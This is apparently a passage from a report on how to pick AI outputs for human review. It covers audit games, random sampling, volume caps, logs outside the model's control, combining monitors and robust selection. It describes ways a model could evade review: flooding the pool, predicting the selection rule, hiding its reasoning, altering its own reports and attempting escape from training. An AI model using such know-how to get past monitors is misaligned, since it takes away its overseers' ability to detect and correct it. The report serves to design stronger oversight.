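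Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reviewers can't recognise this kind of act, and otherwise each act has a 2% chance of detection. The average is still 1% per act, but the chance of catching at least one of 100 acts falls to 43%, and it stays below 50% however many acts there are.

The random slice alone gives much worse odds. With a 0.006% chance of review and a detection rate of 80%, reviewers would have a 0.5% chance of catching at least one of 100 unflagged acts. They would have a 50% chance of catching at least one only after about 14,400 acts.

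### Ranking flags against an adaptive opponent

Audit games extend the inspection game to many kinds of alert. Suppose a monitor raises 200 severe flags and 200 mild ones each week, and reviewers can read only one of the two sets. An unread violation does 2 units of harm if flagged severe and 1 if flagged mild. An opponent who knows the policy, but not this week's random draw, picks the kind of violation that does more harm on average.

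| Chance of reading the severe flags | Expected harm from a severe violation | Expected harm from a mild violation | Opponent's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If overseers always read the severe flags, the opponent can commit mild violations without being caught. Tossing a fair coin to choose between severe and mild flags does not lower the expected harm. Reading the severe flags two weeks in three lowers it by a third, and the opponent then gains nothing by switching between severe and mild violations.

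*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to access records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Staff there opened electronic patient records about 1.8 million times each workday, which triggered more than 30,000 alerts. The paper's auditing policy draws the order of alert types at random and caps the time that auditors can spend on each type, so that one busy type can't use up all the auditing time. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the order is fixed, so Yan and colleagues developed approximate methods, which clearly outperformed policies that ignored how violators would react.

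Yan and colleagues assume that violators can't change the normal volume of alerts, because they would lose more than they gained by manipulating it. This assumption may not hold for AI oversight, since a model that produces much of the traffic might be able to change the volume while losing almost nothing.

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, let both sides adapt over time. The attacker knows which alerts are waiting, what the defender inspected before, and the probabilities behind the next choice, but not its outcome. The method finds a defence by repeating three steps:

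1. Train a neural network to find the best attack on the current mix of defences.
2. Train another to find the best defence against the current mix of attacks.
3. Add both to the lists of options and recalculate the best mix for each side.

On network intrusion data, the resulting policy did 50% better than spreading inspections evenly across alert types, which in turn did much better than the fixed priorities built into the detection software. On credit card fraud data, the policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse on the fraud data than spreading inspections evenly, because they planned for only one period at a time.

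The policy also worked well when its assumptions were wrong. Misjudging the attacker's resources worsened its results by only about 5% in the intrusion tests, and the policy still performed best against attackers who followed simpler strategies.

These results favor randomization, but Tong and colleagues excluded an attack that raised no alerts, because no ordering of alerts could catch it. Their method also needs a list of possible attacks, with the damage each does and the alerts it tends to raise. A team overseeing a new model has no such list for unfamiliar failure modes.

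### A minimum chance for every output

The simplest defence is to give every output a minimum probability of being selected for review, so that no behaviour is certain to escape it. The random slice does this if the team draws it from the whole pool, before any filtering and after the outputs are final.

With 200 readings and a million transcripts, the minimum chance that any transcript is read can't exceed 0.02%, even if the team gives up every other selection method. Raising it from 0.006% to 0.012% takes another 60 readings. If those come from the review-value quota, where one transcript in four is bad, the team finds about 15 fewer bad transcripts a week, so raising the minimum for every transcript is a poor use of readings.

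It makes more sense to raise the minimum chance of review for outputs that could do the most damage. If 10,000 transcripts come from agents with access to sensitive systems, reviewing 30 of them at random gives each a 0.3% chance of being read, which is 50 times the general minimum. Overseers should define this group by the agents' permissions, because the model can't change those by wording its output differently.

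Automated checks can raise the minimum further. Running the expensive trio of monitors on a random 1% of the pool would cost about $8,900 a week and give every transcript a 1% chance of a closer look. These checks don't replace human readings, because the monitors may all miss the same problems.

### Limits on sources and features outside the model's control

A source that produces many transcripts can leave fewer readings for all the others. Suppose one automated job normally produces 10,000 of the million transcripts, then adds another million harmless ones. Under uniform selection, about 30 of the 60 random readings now go to that job, and transcripts from other sources are half as likely to be reviewed.

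Capping the job at five readings would protect the other transcripts, but each transcript from the job would have only a 0.0005% chance of review, making a harmful one harder to find than before. A team that uses caps should therefore investigate sudden jumps in volume. The same kind of cap can limit a source's total weight in facility location, which otherwise favours large groups.

Selection is also harder for the model to influence when it uses records that the model doesn't write, such as network logs, file changes, permissions and payments. In 4% of the violations in the purchasing experiment, the model never mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning. Searching the reasoning for the rule would miss those violations, but comparing each purchase with the list of certified vendors would catch them all. These records take work to collect and rarely show why an action was wrong, so people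 still need the transcript.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the reliability of reported data as part of the game, because the inspected party can alter the data to conceal a violation. A team can check for such alterations by comparing an agent's account of its work with machine logs for a random sample of transcripts.

The logs must also be outside the agent's control. In another experiment by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the central record. When that organisation cheated, 71 crimes by its own agents went through, and none of the 42 complaints against them was upheld. When every organisation could verify a shared record, the same cheating led to no crimes in ten runs.

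### Several scores and robust selection

With several monitors, a transcript stays out of the queue only if it misleads all of them. If two monitors each have the same recall and false-positive rate as the one in the worked week, and their errors are independent, queueing every transcript that either one flags raises recall from 80% to 96%. It also roughly doubles the false alarms, to about 19,100, and lowers precision from 4% to about 2.5%. Similar monitors would tend to make the same errors, so recall would rise less.

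Coverage scores can work together in a similar way. Adding them up allows a high score on one measure to hide a low score on another. Robust submodular selection instead maximizes the lowest score,

min(f₁(S), f₂(S), …, fₘ(S)),

where each f measures coverage in a different way, such as by topic, by action or by machine logs.

Suppose a reviewer can read two of four transcripts, and the four transcripts cover separate parts of the pool, so their percentages can be added.

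| Transcript | Coverage by topic | Coverage by action |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 5% |
| Q | 45% | 15% |
| R | 10% | 40% |
| T | 20% | 20% |

P and Q have the highest total, but cover only 20% of the pool by action. Q and R cover 55% by both measures, which is the best lower score of any pair. The ordinary greedy algorithm misses this pair if it tries to raise the lower score directly. It picks T first, because T has the best lower score on its own, then adds Q and ends at 35%.

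Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, solved this with an algorithm called submodular saturation:

1. Choose a target that every score should reach.
2. Count each score only up to the target, and add up the results. This sum is submodular, so the greedy algorithm works well on it.
3. Pick transcripts greedily until every score reaches the target or the readings run out.
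4. Raise the target after a success, lower it after a failure, and repeat.

With a target of 55% in the example, the algorithm picks Q first. P would then add only 15 points to the total because coverage by topic stops counting at 55%. R would add 50, so the algorithm picks R and reaches the target.

To guarantee the best possible worst case for a given budget, the algorithm may have to select more transcripts than that budget allows. Krause and colleagues proved that no practical algorithm can offer a better guarantee unless P = NP. Saturation can also be slow. *Localized Distributional Robustness in Submodular Multi-Task Subset Selection* (2024) found that it had the best worst-case performance of three methods in a test on choosing satellites, but took much longer to run.

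With robust selection, a harmful transcript on an ordinary topic can still stand out by its actions or logs. But the worst-covered measure controls the selection, so a noisy measure, or one the model can easily influence, could take up most of the readings. The selection is also fixed for a given pool, so an opponent who knew the measures might predict it. A team should therefore use robust selection for the coverage quota and keep the random slice separate.

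### Secrecy about the rule

Keeping the selection rule secret makes it harder for a model to learn, but a team shouldn't depend on secrecy. The model may find the rule in files it can read, or infer it from which outputs overseers respond to. *Audit Games* (2013) applies a principle from computer security, that an audit should still work when its method is public. In the paper's game, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the adversary then chooses the best response.

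A sensible compromise is to design the selection rule as though the model knew it, and keep only the random draw secret. In the game that Tong and colleagues studied, an attacker with less information can only do worse, so hiding the rule too would be an added benefit. But hiding it makes the review harder for outsiders to judge. The experiment with purchasing assistants adds a reason not to tell models the odds of an audit when those odds are low.

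### Keeping review findings out of training rewards

None of these defences reduces training pressure. The direct remedy is not to reward a model for passing the same monitors and reviews that the team uses to measure its behaviour. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from training environments, and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Keeping training signals separate from measurement takes care, and Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking.

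A team that does not penalise each example reviewers find gives up the quickest way to correct a fault. It can still use the findings to fix the tasks that taught the behaviour, as Anthropic did in February, or to write new tests. It can also reserve one monitor and part of the random slice for measurement only.

If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one in which reviewers found the fewest faults, the choice favours versions that behave well, but also versions whose faults reviewers tend to miss. A review that was not used to choose the version gives a fairer estimate of how it behaves.
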